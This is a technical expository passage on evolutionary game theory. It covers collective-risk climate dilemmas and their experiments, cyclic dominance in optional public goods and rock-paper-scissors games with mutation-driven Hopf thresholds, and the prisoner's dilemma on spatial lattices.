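The fold appears in a model with an infinite population. Santos and Pacheco also studied populations of 50, because many groups that face such problems, from hunting parties to climate summits, are small. At each step, one individual compares itself with another at random and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the other's payoff advantage and β = 5. Individuals therefore usually copy those who do better, but sometimes copy those who do worse. In one step in a hundred, an individual switches strategy by mistake, regardless of payoff.

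Two quantities take over from the rest points. The *gradient of selection* is the probability that the number of contributors rises by one, minus the probability that it falls by one. With k contributors in a population of Z it equals

(k/Z)(1 − k/Z) tanh(β(f_C − f_D)/2),

where f_C and f_D are the average payoffs of contributors and defectors. Its sign shows which way imitation pushes. The *stationary distribution* is the share of time that the population spends at each number of contributors in the long run, errors included. It follows from the step probabilities, since in the long run the population must move from k to k + 1 contributors as often as it moves back.

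In an infinite population at r = 0.9, universal defection is permanent. In a population of 50, however, Santos and Pacheco found that high risk leads to a majority of contributors most of the time, wherever the population starts. The barrier of 13% is about seven people, and selection against the first contributors is weak. With an endowment of 1, a contributor among defectors earns 0.1 less than they do. At β = 5, a defector who compares payoffs with that contributor still switches to contributing 38% of the time. A few errors and imitations of this kind are enough to produce seven contributors.

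When errors are rare, the difficulty of drifting against selection grows exponentially with the product of population size and the area between the curve rΓ(x) − c and zero. At r = 0.9 this area is about 0.008 for leaving defection and 0.078 for leaving the stable mixture, so the return to defection is far harder. The two areas are equal at r ≈ 0.44. A large finite population with rare errors would therefore spend most of its time near universal defection at risks between 0.29 and 0.44, although the mixture is already stable there. The long-run outcome changes at 0.44 rather than at the fold, and in a population of 50 the change is gradual.

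A stationary distribution doesn't show how long the first escape takes. In a population of 10,000, the barrier is about 1,300 people and the exponent that determines the wait is 200 times as large as in a population of 50, so the population is effectively stuck.

Santos and Pacheco also conclude that small groups do better than large ones. If the target is half the group and c = 0.1, the replicator equation gives a critical risk of 0.29 for groups of 6, about 0.61 for groups of 24 and 0.86 for groups of 48. In groups of 100, no risk is high enough, because one member's contribution too rarely decides whether the group reaches the target. If the target stays at two contributors, the stable share of contributors at r = 1 is 80% in groups of 4 and only 7% in groups of 48, but 97% of the small groups and 88% of the large ones reach the target. Comparing shares of contributors therefore exaggerates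 the advantage of small groups.

Santos and Pacheco use these results to argue for regional climate agreements over world summits. In their model, each group suffers only from its own failure, which fits flood defences better than global temperature. A region that meets its target still warms if the others miss theirs. Santos and Pacheco also let group sizes vary by placing 500 individuals on a network where a few have very many contacts. When the risk was high, this raised the stable share of contributors and slightly lowered the barrier.

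### Students who could lose their savings

Milinski and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, every member put €0, €2 or €4 into a joint account. If the account held €120 at the end, everyone kept the rest of their money. If not, there was a 10%, 50% or 90% chance that all six lost it, and they knew the chance from the start. Ten groups played under each probability. No group reached the target at 10%, one did at 50%, and five did at 90%. The other five groups at 90% came close.

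The fair share is €20, half the endowment. Suppose each student pays either that amount or nothing, so the group reaches its target only if all six pay. If the other five pay, a student who also pays keeps €20, while one who pays nothing can expect to keep €36 at a risk of 10%, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. Paying is therefore worthwhile only when the risk is above 50%. At 90%, paying spreads only if more than 64% of the population pays at the start. *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2013) derives a similar dividing line for two players whose target equals one player's endowment. If the expected loss is smaller than the fair share, the population learns to stop contributing. If it is larger, there are several equilibria.

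The experiment broadly fits this prediction. Groups almost always failed where the model allows only failure, and they split evenly where it allows both outcomes. But players in the model decide once, whereas the students decided ten times and could watch each other as they went. With repeated decisions, someone can pay early to signal goodwill, pay a fair share each time, or wait and make up what is missing. A one-shot game cannot represent these strategies, so *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2012) simulates their evolution in a finite population. The one-shot model also does not predict a near miss at 90% risk, since any contribution to a group that fails is wasted.

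### When nobody knows where the target is

In Milinski's game, players knew the target but not whether missing it would bring disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, separated uncertainty about the target from uncertainty about the disaster. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, put them in groups of ten, and did not mention climate. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1 for a joint project, and each chip paid €0.05 to every member. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before choosing, each student proposed a target for the group and made a non-binding pledge.

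Ten groups played in each of four conditions. In the first, both the target and the loss were known. In the other three, a computerised wheel determined the loss (between €10 and €20), the target (between 100 and 200 chips) or both, after the students had chosen.

| Condition | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips per group |
|---|---|---|
| Target and loss known | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Loss uncertain | 10 of 10 | 156 |
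| Target uncertain | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both uncertain | 0 of 10 | 80 |

In each of the two groups that failed under certainty, one person bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. Under an uncertain target, 16 of the 20 groups stayed at or below 100 chips, which made the loss inevitable. The other four reduced the probability of loss to between 80% and 93%, but all four still suffered it.

The payoffs explain the collapse. When the target is exactly 150 chips and everyone buys 15, a player who withholds one expensive chip saves €0.95, after subtracting the lost return, but loses €15. When the target may lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the probability of the loss by one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from this and €0.05 from the return, but the chip costs €1. The chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so everyone would be better off if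 the group bought 200 chips, yet no one has a reason to buy their share. Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't change these incentives, because only the average loss enters the calculation.

The replicator equation gives the same result. Suppose groups again have six members, and the target is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6. The chance that a given member is pivotal is then 1/6, whatever the others do, so Γ has no peak and the two interior rest points disappear. The game becomes an ordinary public goods game, in which contributing raises a member's expected payoff only if r/6 > c. At c = 0.1 this requires a risk above 0.6, compared with 0.29 for a known target of three. At c = 0.2 no risk is high enough, whereas a risk of 0.58 is enough with the known target.

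Groups with a known target did much better in this experiment than in Milinski's, although the model predicts the opposite. If each student chooses between 15 chips and none, the boundary between the basins is at 89% contributors, compared with 64% in Milinski's game at a risk of 90%. The pledges are the most likely reason for the better result, because they let students see, before they paid, that the others intended to pay too. When the target was known, 98% of the students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when only the target was uncertain, 82% bought fewer. Certainty about the loss may also have helped, since Milinski's students had a 10% chance of escaping the loss without paying.

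A second study, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), examines how much uncertainty about the target undermines cooperation. If the group buys enough chips for the highest possible target, and the range of possible targets is w chips wide, a member who withholds one expensive chip saves €0.95 but raises the probability of losing €15 by 1/w. Contributing the chip is therefore better for the member as long as w is below 15/0.95, or about 15.8. When uncertainty rises above this critical threshold, the game changes from one with a safe equilibrium to a prisoner's dilemma.

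| Possible targets | Width w | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

At a width of 10, the six groups that fell short of full safety each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. At widths of 20 and 30, every group suffered the loss. The results in the first and last rows match those of the 2012 study exactly, so they probably come from the same sessions and do not count as a replication.

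Success drops at the dividing line the theory predicts. But with ten groups per condition, the data cannot show how sharp the drop is. The share of students who kept their pledges also declined steadily across all five widths, and a gradual loss of trust would produce much the same results. The prediction of zero contributions beyond the line was wrong, mainly because many students still bought the cheap chips.

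Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that better forecasts of climate tipping points will change behaviour only if they reduce uncertainty past the dividing line. They think this is unlikely and recommend artificial penalties, such as the trade restrictions that the Montreal Protocol used to protect the ozone layer. A country that stays out of the agreement loses trade with its members, and it loses more as membership grows. Such a rule raises C and can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

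Real dangers may also grow gradually, without a single target. In *Averting group failures in collective-risk social dilemmas*, Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2012) simulated groups on a lattice, with each group's risk falling gradually as its contributions approached the target. A steep fall in risk near the target favoured cooperation when the target was moderate, but a gentler fall worked better when nearly everyone had to contribute.

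### Extra outcomes in the models of 2026

Several models published in 2026 relax the assumption that the risk and the cost are fixed. The simplest change is to let the risk vary from game to game. In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026), the risk is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Besides contributors and defectors, the model includes *adaptive* players, who pay a fee to learn the risk and contribute only if it exceeds their tolerance.

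Without errors, a finite population always ends up with only one of the three types. When the types started in equal shares, adaptive players took over more often than chance would predict if the fee was low and their tolerance was moderate. Cooperation was highest when the fee and tolerance were both low, because tolerant players rarely contribute. With errors and high tolerance, the population cooperated less than it would have without adaptive players.

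A population made up entirely of adaptive players is another end state, but the payoffs imply that it is not stable under the replicator equation. The target is always smaller than the group, so a single defector among adaptive players is safe whenever they are, and saves both the fee and the contribution. Defectors can therefore invade, and a large population would not stay in this state. Zhou and colleagues' result concerns how often chance and selection carry a small population there.

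*Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* finds a new stable state. In its standard case, groups of five play a public goods game with multiplier 2.3 and contribution 1. Disaster strikes with probability 1 − e^(−1.4d), where d is the number of defectors in the group, and costs each member 4. Some cooperators, called *protectors*, pay a further 0.4 to provide a service such as disease surveillance. If at least two members provide it, the service reduces the probability of disaster by a fraction ω for everyone, including defectors.

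For small ω there are two stable states, universal cooperation without protectors and universal defection. At ω ≈ 0.525 a fold adds a third, in which defectors and protectors coexist. Protectors make up 27% of the population in this state at the fold and 50% at ω = 0.9. The average payoff in the coexistence state at ω = 0.9 is about −0.6, compared with 1.3 under universal cooperation and −4 under universal defection.

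A better service does not help protection get started. A single protector among defectors cannot meet the quorum, so ω does not affect that player's payoff, and the growth rate of rare protectors is about −0.93 for every ω. Universal defection is also stable in Santos and Pacheco's model because no player can change the group's outcome alone. A larger quorum makes the mixture harder to sustain. It is stable only above ω = 0.66 if the quorum is three and above 0.83 if it is four. The mixture still exists at lower values, but ordinary cooperators can invade it there.

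Behaviour can also change the risk itself. In *Coevolutionary dynamics via adaptive feedback in collective-risk social dilemma game*, Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2023) let the risk rise with the share of defectors and fall with the share of contributors, so that it stays constant at one particular share of contributors. In a group of N that needs M contributors, a contribution is most likely to decide whether the group reaches its target when the share of contributors is (M−1)/(N−1). If the share that keeps the risk constant is above this value, a state with partial cooperation and moderate risk is stable, because a fall in the share of contributors makes each contribution more likely to be decisive, and the share recovers. When the two shares are equal, this correction vanishes and a Hopf bifurcation occurs.

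In *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026) also let the cost of contributing vary. The cost falls when many people contribute and rises when the risk is high, staying between 0.1 and 0.3. Groups have eight members with an endowment of 2, and the target is five contributors. The worst state, in which everyone defects and both risk and cost are at their maximum, is always stable. Depending on the feedback strengths, it is either the only stable state or one of two or three.

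In one of their examples the risk stays at 1 in all three states. Contributors make up about 77% of the population when the cost is at its upper limit and about 86% when it is at its lower limit. Each of these two states keeps the cost at its limit, because the cost rises when fewer than 80% contribute and falls when more do. In other examples the extra states have a moderate risk, as in the model of Liu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues suggest that a temporary subsidy could move a population out of the worst state. With the risk fixed at 1, cutting the cost from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the share of contributors needed at the start from about 36% to 24%, but some contributors are still needed at the start as long as the cost is above zero.

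## Games whose strategies beat each other in a circle

In a well-mixed population with two strategies, the share of players using one of them describes the whole state. Under fixed rules that share cannot cycle, so the population always settles. Cycling requires a second changing quantity, such as a third strategy or a resource that the players use up. If each of three strategies loses to the next, and the last loses to the first, the population may cycle through them indefinitely. In such games, a critical threshold can separate settling from cycling.

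### Staying out of the public goods game

In the compulsory public goods game, everyone ends up defecting unless the multiplier r exceeds the group size N. *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2001) adds the option of not playing. Of the N people invited to each game, cooperators join and pay 1 into the pot, defectors join and pay nothing, and *abstainers*, called loners in the literature, stay out and earn a fixed payoff σ. The organiser multiplies the pot by r and divides it among those who joined. If only one person joins, no game takes place and that person also earns σ. The model assumes σ is between 0 and r − 1, so abstaining is better than a game among defectors but worse than a game among cooperators.

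With N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, a player who keeps the money while everyone else contributes earns 2.4 instead of 2, as in the compulsory game, so defectors spread. Defectors who play only each other earn nothing, while abstainers earn 1, so abstainers spread next. Once almost everyone abstains, the few games that still take place have two participants. Two cooperators in such a game earn 2 each, twice what abstainers earn, so cooperation returns.

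A mixture of all three strategies can be a rest point only if r exceeds 2. As in the compulsory game, contributing raises a player's own payoff only if there are fewer than r participants, and the smallest possible game has two. If r is 2 or less, contributing never raises the player's payoff, so defectors gain on cooperators in every state. If r exceeds 2, contributing benefits the contributor in pairs, and when most people abstain, nearly all games are pairs.

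Averaging over all possible numbers of participants gives the exact condition. With z for the share of abstainers, Fellner, Latos and Suzuki (2018), in *Large-time asymptotics of a public goods game model with diffusion*, write the average advantage of defecting over contributing as

D(z) = 1 + (r − 1)z^(N−1) − (r/N)(1 − z^N)/(1 − z).

At z = 0, D equals 1 − r/N, which is positive because r is smaller than N. Close to z = 1, D is approximately (N − 1)(1 − z)(1 − r/2), the chance of finding one partner times the loss from contributing in a pair. If r exceeds 2, this is negative, and D changes sign exactly once between z = 0 and z = 1.

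Let q be the share of cooperators among the participants. The replicator equation becomes

dq/dt = −q(1 − q) D(z)

dz/dt = z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1)) [σ − (r − 1)q].

The second bracket compares σ with (r − 1)q, the average payoff in a game that takes place. At the interior rest point, D(z) = 0 and q = σ/(r − 1). For N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, abstainers make up about 46% of the population and half of the participants cooperate. Other multipliers, with N = 5 and σ = 1, give these rest points:

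| Multiplier r | Abstainers | Cooperators among participants | Cooperators in the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 83% | 83% | 14% |
| 2.5 | 66% | 67% | 23% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% | 27% |
| 4 | 20% | 33% | 27% |

As r falls towards 2, the rest point moves into the corner where everyone abstains. According to EvoLudo, a tutorial site by the model's authors, when r is below 2 every path leaves that corner and returns to it, so participation rises once and then dies out. Above 2, raising r draws more people in but lowers the share of participants who contribute, because the average payoff from joining cannot exceed σ at the rest point.

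### Closed orbits

The population doesn't settle at this rest point. Cooperators gain on defectors while abstainers exceed 46%, and abstainers decline while cooperators exceed half of the participants, so the state circles around the balance. Whether it spirals in or out depends on the following quantity:

H = −σ ln q − (r − 1 − σ) ln(1 − q) + h(z),

where h is the function whose slope is −D(z)/[z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1))]. Differentiating H along a path gives [σ − (r − 1)q]D from the terms in q and the same expression with a minus sign from h, so H never changes. It has a single minimum, at the rest point, and its contour lines are closed loops around that minimum. Each path therefore follows one loop forever, and the starting state determines which one. Small loops take about 18 units of time in the example.

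These orbits sustain cooperation without making anyone better off in the long run. The share of abstainers grows at a rate equal to their payoff, σ, minus the average payoff. Over a full loop the share returns to its starting value, so the average payoff over the loop must equal σ, which is what everyone would have earned by abstaining.

A rest point surrounded by closed orbits is a *centre*. Disturbances neither die out nor grow, so chance events move a finite population from one orbit to another. Fellner and colleagues also let the strategies diffuse through space. They proved that when r is less than N but greater than both 2 and N/3, the differences between places disappear and the whole region ends up on one of the same orbits.

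Dirk Semmann, Hans-Jürgen Krambeck and Manfred Milinski tested the circle on people in 2003. The review *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014) reports that the option to stay out reduced the number of people in each game and that cooperation benefited through oscillations over time. The reduction is relevant evidence because, in the model, smaller games make contributing worthwhile again. Another review, *Evolutionary games on graphs*, counts the experiment as verification of the rock-paper-scissors dynamics. In a later experiment, 90 undergraduates at Wenzhou University played repeated games in groups of five with the same option, and cooperators, defectors and abstainers coexisted widely. Neither experiment can show whether the loops are closed, because slowly shrinking swings would look very similar over a few dozen rounds.

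### Rock-paper-scissors

In the children's game each choice beats one of the others and loses to the third. As an evolutionary game, let the winner of a meeting gain w, the loser lose l, and a tie pay nothing. The even mixture, with a third of the population on each strategy, is always a rest point. Its stability follows from the product V of the three shares, which is largest at the even mixture and zero on the edges, where a strategy is missing. For shares a, b and c, the replicator equation gives

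d(ln V)/dt = (w − l) [1 − 3(ab + bc + ca)].

The term in square brackets is zero at the even mixture and positive everywhere else. If w exceeds l, V rises along every path and the population spirals into the even mixture. If w equals l, V stays constant and the orbits are closed, as in the optional public goods game. If l exceeds w, V falls and the population spirals out toward the edges.

In the last case, the rarest strategy's share quickly falls to extreme lows. Suppose that nearly everyone plays rock and a share ε plays paper. Paper grows at rate w, so it takes a time of about ln(1/ε)/w to become common. Meanwhile scissors shrinks at rate l, from a sizeable share to roughly ε^(l/w), and it has to recover from that level once paper dominates. With w = 1 and l = 1.2, a strategy that starts at 1% falls to about 0.035% one lap later and to one in a million after two laps. Each period in which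 one strategy dominates lasts 1.2 times as long as the one before. A real population eventually loses one strategy, and the strategy it used to beat then eliminates the third.

Zeeman proved that these three patterns are the only ones in games of this kind, even if the payoffs differ from pair to pair. The mixture is then uneven, and it is stable if the product of the three win payoffs exceeds the product of the three losses. With wins of 1, 1 and 4 and losses of 1.5 each, the products are 4 and about 3.4, so the mixture is stable even though the loser loses more than the winner gains in two of the three contests.

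The plain equation therefore has no *limit cycle* here, meaning an isolated cycle that neighbouring paths approach or leave. Cycles exist only when the two products are exactly equal, and then they fill the whole space. Every Hopf bifurcation with three strategies is degenerate in this way, so Zeeman needed a fourth strategy to get a lasting cycle. He also corrected an example of Taylor and Jonker, in which a computer had suggested that a small attracting cycle appears when a payoff passes 3. The rest point in fact changes from attracting to repelling there, without such a cycle. Zeeman proved that rock-paper-scissors games have no isolated cycles and conjectured the same for three-strategy games whose pattern survives small changes in payoffs. Kuperman (2026), in *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics*, treats the general statement as established.

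### The threshold that mutation creates

In *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (Mobilia, 2009), each strategy mutates into each of the other two at the same rate μ. This adds μ(1 − 3a) to the rate of change of a strategy's share a. The term is positive when the strategy is missing, so the population can no longer come arbitrarily close to losing a strategy.

To find out whether the even mixture is stable, write u, v and s for the small deviations of rock, paper and scissors from 1/3. They add up to zero. Rock gains w from scissors and loses l to paper, and the population's average payoff does not change to first order, so

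du/dt = (1/3)(ws − lv) − 3μu.

Because v + s = −u, this equals

du/dt = [(l − w)/6 − 3μ] u + [(w + l)/6] (s − v),

with matching equations for the other two. The term with s − v only carries the state around the centre, since its contributions to the change in u² + v² + s² cancel across the three equations. The distance from the centre therefore grows or shrinks at the rate in the square brackets, and the eigenvalues are

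λ = (l − w)/6 − 3μ ± i √3(w + l)/6.

The real part is zero at

μ = (l − w)/18.

Above this mutation rate, the even mixture is stable. Below it, paths move away from the centre but cannot reach the edges, so they settle on a cycle in between. Mutation turns the degenerate bifurcation into an ordinary Hopf bifurcation.

With w = 1 and l = 1.2, the threshold is 0.2/18, or about 0.011. One lap near the threshold takes about 10 units of time. At μ = 0.02, disturbances shrink by a factor of e in 37 units. At μ = 0.01, they grow by that factor every 300 units, or about 30 laps. Mobilia's approximation for small cycles gives each share a swing of about 15 percentage points either side of a third at μ = 0.01, compared with about 5 points at μ = 0.011. The cycle's size grows as the square root of the distance from the threshold, so the onset is continuous but steep. For l = 1.225 and μ = 0.001, each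 share swings between almost 0 and almost 100% in Mobilia's numerical solution.

The factor of 18 depends on which strategies can mutate into which others. Toupo and Strogatz (2015), in *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations*, examined many mutation patterns, including a single one-way route from rock to paper. If k routes are open and the even mixture remains a rest point, the threshold is (l − w)/(3k), because each open route contributes −μ to the sum of the two eigenvalues and selection contributes (l − w)/3. The factor is 18 when all six routes are open and 6 when only two strategies mutate into each other.

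Mutation along a single route shifts the rest point, but its threshold is close to (l − w)/3 when l − w is small. The threshold curve is the same whether rock mutates into paper or paper into rock, and Toupo and Strogatz could not explain why. If paper mutates into rock, against the direction of selection, a high enough mutation rate also lets rock and paper coexist without scissors. In every mutation pattern they studied, stable cycles appear for arbitrarily small μ and l − w, though they did not prove this for all patterns.

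Mutation affects the optional public goods game differently, because its cycles are neutral without mutation. In the example with r = 3, adding uniform mutation gives the eigenvalues at the interior rest point a real part of about −3.4μ. At μ = 0.01 the oscillations shrink by nearly half each cycle, and the population settles at the rest point. Baek, Yi and Jeong (2017), in *Duality between cooperation and defection*, found the same effect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and players who copy their partner's last move. Without mutation, the rest point with all three strategies is a centre, and a small mutation rate makes it stable. Closed orbits are therefore a poor prediction for any population in which people occasionally try another strategy at random.

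### Tracing a threshold by numerical continuation

Symmetry made the formula for uniform mutation easy to derive. In most models, the rest point moves when the parameters change, and a formula for the threshold is unwieldy or does not exist. In those cases, *numerical continuation* traces the boundary point by point.

Suppose that w = 1 and the only mutation is from rock to paper. A point on the Hopf boundary then has four unknowns, which are the share of rock, the share of paper, l, and μ. They must satisfy three equations, two that keep the shares constant and one that makes the real part of the eigenvalues zero. This normally leaves a curve of solutions, which the computer follows from one known point. At l = 1.5, the boundary is at μ = 0.1559 and rises with a slope of about 0.28. Extending it in a straight line to l = 1.6 predicts μ = 0.1839. Newton's method, which repeatedly solves a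 linear approximation of the equations, corrects this to 0.1833, the same value that Toupo and Strogatz's exact formula for this boundary gives. The next step starts from the corrected point.

If the curve bends back on itself, the program measures its steps along the curve instead of along l, so it can pass the fold. Because it solves for rest points directly, it also finds unstable ones, which a simulation never settles on, and it avoids the lag that blurs a parameter sweep near a threshold. But it needs explicit equations, and it can miss solutions that do not connect to the curve it is following.

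Kouvaris, Requejo and colleagues (2018), in *Chimera states in a network-organized public goods game with destructive agents*, used the method on a game in which the third strategy earns nothing and inflicts damage d on those who play. With groups of five and r = 3, they found a Hopf point at one value of the mutation rate μ, then traced it as d and μ varied. Cycles appear when the damage rises or the mutation rate falls. The population settles to a steady state at d = 0.25 and μ = 0.006, but cycles at d = 0.27 and μ = 0.004.

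Kouvaris and colleagues, who also use "continuation" for an ordinary sweep, linked 1,000 such populations in a ring and slowly raised d. At first, only some stretches of the ring cycled in sync, and then the whole ring suddenly synchronized. When they lowered d again, the mixed pattern returned at a different value of d, so synchronization between coupled cycles can show hysteresis even where each cycle begins gradually.

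### Gentle and abrupt onsets

The eigenvalues locate a Hopf bifurcation but do not determine what the population does just past it. In a *supercritical* bifurcation, as in Mobilia's model, a small stable cycle grows out of the rest point. In a *subcritical* one, an unstable cycle surrounds the still-stable rest point and marks the edge of its basin of attraction. The unstable cycle shrinks as the parameter approaches the threshold. When it reaches the rest point, the population has to move to a distant state.

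Kuperman's model contains both kinds. It has no mutation. Each strategy's growth rate gains the term x(1 − x)/(x + a), where x is the strategy's share. The factor 1 − x represents crowding among carriers of the same strategy, and x/(x + a) represents the difficulty of finding a mate when they are rare, which is greater for larger a. The extra term shifts the real part of both eigenvalues by a third of its slope at x = 1/3. The even mixture then loses stability when w − l falls below

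2(3a − 1)/(1 + 3a)².

When a is above 1/3, this threshold is positive, so the mixture can be unstable even though wins exceed losses. The onset is abrupt if a is below 2/3 and gentle if a is above 2/3.

With a = 1 and w + l = 2, the threshold is w − l = 0.25. As w − l falls below it, a small cycle appears and grows, and it reaches the edges when w − l gets to 0. With a = 0.3 the threshold is −0.055, and the sequence is quite different:

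| w − l | Long-run outcome at a = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| Above about 0.11 | Even mixture |
| 0 to 0.11 | Even mixture or a large stable cycle |
| −0.055 to 0 | Even mixture or swings ever closer to the edges |
| Below −0.055 | Swings ever closer to the edges |

A population at the even mixture stays there as w − l falls to −0.055, and then its swings grow until they approach the edges. If w − l rises again and no strategy has died out, the swings no longer approach the edges once w − l reaches 0, but they continue as a large cycle until 0.11, where the population returns to the mixture. This is hysteresis between rest and motion. The change at 0.11 is a fold of cycles, in which the stable cycle meets the unstable one and both vanish. The fold does not show up in the eigenvalues of the even mixture, so Kuperman located it by numerically tracking a path's distance from the centre after each lap.

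The model suits competing strains better than behaviours, because it treats mating and crowding as happening separately within each strategy. Kuperman also holds the total population constant, as researchers can do in a laboratory by diluting a culture. If the total can vary, the added term always stabilises the even mixture in a population whose overall size is stable, though for some payoffs wide swings can still carry the population to the edges.

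An abrupt change can also occur without an unstable cycle or a change in payoffs. In *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation*, Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen (2025) divided a population into two groups that play the optional public goods game together but imitate only their own members. Both groups face the same payoffs, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors grows at the same rate in each. If that ratio starts out twice as high in one group, it stays twice as high, and the same holds for the ratio of cooperators to abstainers. These two comparisons between the groups therefore act as parameters set by the starting state.

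In the examples, seven people are invited to each game, r = 4, σ = 1, and the first group makes up 70% of the population. Both groups settle down when the first starts with 20% cooperators, 14% defectors and 66% abstainers, and the second with 55%, 10% and 35%. When the first starts with 30%, 40% and 30%, and the second with 10%, 80% and 10%, the swings grow until they run along the edges of the state space. Closed orbits exist only on the line between the two regimes. A population without separate groups lies exactly on this line, so its orbits are closed. No small cycle appears when the line is crossed, so the long-run outcome jumps from rest to the widest possible swings.

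Despite the paper's title, imitation within groups does not raise the level of cooperation. At every interior rest point, about 44% of the whole population abstains and 19% cooperates, no matter how the groups differ. The regimes also depend on lasting differences between the groups. With uniform mutation, two groups facing the same payoffs would gradually become alike, and the population would behave as a single group again.

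### Cycles in the laboratory

Small populations can oscillate on either side of a Hopf threshold. Mobilia simulated rock-paper-scissors with random births and deaths and found large, irregular swings even where the equations predict a stable mixture. After a disturbance, the population circles back toward that mixture, and random disturbances with a frequency close to that of the circling build up. Oscillations in an experiment with a few dozen people are therefore good evidence that the strategies beat each other in a circle, but weak evidence about whether a larger group would settle into a stable mixture.

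The clearest laboratory result that Mobilia cites comes from three strains of *E. coli* that beat each other in a circle. When the strains were thoroughly mixed, two of them soon died out, but all three survived when they grew in a spatial setting. The extinctions in the mixed population fit the case where l exceeds w, in which the population's swings approach the edges. They fit w = l equally well, since chance then moves the population outwards from loop to loop until a strategy disappears. The experiment therefore rules out only a strongly attracting mixture.

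An experimenter could separate these explanations by imitating mutation, regularly replacing a small part of the mixed culture with equal amounts of all three strains. Replacing a fraction m per unit of time has the same effect as uniform mutation at μ = m/3, so the predicted threshold is m = (l − w)/6. If l exceeds w by 0.2, cycles should persist when the experimenter replaces less than about 3.3% of the culture per unit of time, and die down above that. If w equals l, even a tiny replacement rate should damp them, leaving only irregular swings due to chance, which are smaller in larger cultures.

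## The prisoner's dilemma among neighbours on a lattice or network

Defectors always win the prisoner's dilemma in a well-mixed population, but people and microbes often interact only with their neighbours. When strategies spread by copying between neighbours, cooperators tend to end up beside other cooperators and so receive much of the benefit they produce. Their clusters can survive among defectors if the temptation to defect is below a critical threshold. The replicator equation cannot predict this threshold because it does not include who interacts with whom.

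Much of the work on this effect uses a prisoner's dilemma with one adjustable payoff, the *temptation* b > 1, which a defector earns from a cooperator. Two cooperators earn 1 each and all other payoffs are zero, so R = 1, T = b and S = P = 0. With B = 0 and C = 1 − b, the replicator equation becomes dx/dt = −(b − 1)x²(1 − x), so cooperators die out in a mixed population for any b > 1.

### A lattice without chance

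In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put the prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice, with one player at each site. In the version they analysed most thoroughly, each player plays against its eight surrounding neighbours and itself. Each player then adopts the strategy of the highest earner among those nine, with everyone updating at once. Only the starting pattern is random.

A cooperator's total is a whole number from 1 to 9, and a defector's is b times a whole number from 0 to 8. Raising b changes who copies whom only when a defector's total passes a cooperator's. The outcome therefore stays the same over intervals of b and changes in steps at fractions such as 5/4 and 9/5.

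When b is between 9/5 and 2, cooperators and defectors can each invade the other. Along a straight border, a defector touches three cooperators and earns 3b, while the cooperators facing it earn 6. If b is below 2, the defector switches and the cooperators advance. At the corner of a square block of nine defectors, a defector touches five cooperators and earns 5b. No cooperator can earn more than 9, so if b is above 9/5, the cooperators around the corner switch and the defectors advance. If the starting pattern is symmetrical, these invasions produce the ever-changing ornaments shown in EvoLudo's *Evolutionary kaleidoscopes*.

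Cooperators advance along straight borders only if neighbouring defectors switch together. If b = 1.83 and a single border defector switches to cooperation, it earns 4, while each defector beside it touches four cooperators and earns 7.32. None of the cooperators next to it earns more than 7, so it switches back at its next turn. Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance found in 1993 that everyone ended up defecting when players updated one at a time. Nowak and his colleagues replied that the timing matters only for b between about 1.8 and 2.

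Saif and Gade (2009), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*, studied cases between synchronous and asynchronous updating by letting each player update with probability p at each step. At b = 1.83, on a lattice 60 sites wide, cooperators survived only when p was above about 0.9. In this range of b, cooperation therefore depends on nearly all players updating at the same time, which happens in few real populations.

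### Copying with noise

Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, used a rule with more chance in it. Players play with themselves and their four nearest neighbours. The computer picks a random player X and one of its neighbours Y. As in Santos and Pacheco's model, X adopts Y's strategy with probability

W = 1 / (1 + e^(−(E_Y − E_X)/K)),

where E_X and E_Y are the two players' total payoffs and K is the noise. If Y earns 0.5 more than X, then X copies Y 99% of the time at K = 0.1 and 73% of the time at K = 0.5.

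Szabó and Tőke simulated square lattices with 200 to 1,000 sites on a side. Both strategies survive when b lies between two thresholds. Defectors die out below the lower threshold, and cooperators die out above the upper one. Close to each threshold, the share of the vanishing strategy is proportional to a power of the distance from the threshold, and the table gives that exponent.

| Noise K | Strategy that vanishes | Threshold b | Exponent |
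|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Cooperators | 1.8472 | 0.56 ± 0.03 |
| 0.5 | Defectors | 1.2687 | 0.62 ± 0.05 |
| 0.5 | Cooperators | 1.6644 | 0.59 ± 0.03 |

At noise K = 0.1 and b = 1.4, about half of the players cooperate. A few defectors still survive at b = 1.222, so the lower threshold for coexistence at this noise is below that value. Raising K to 0.5 narrows the range of coexistence by raising the lower threshold and reducing the upper one.

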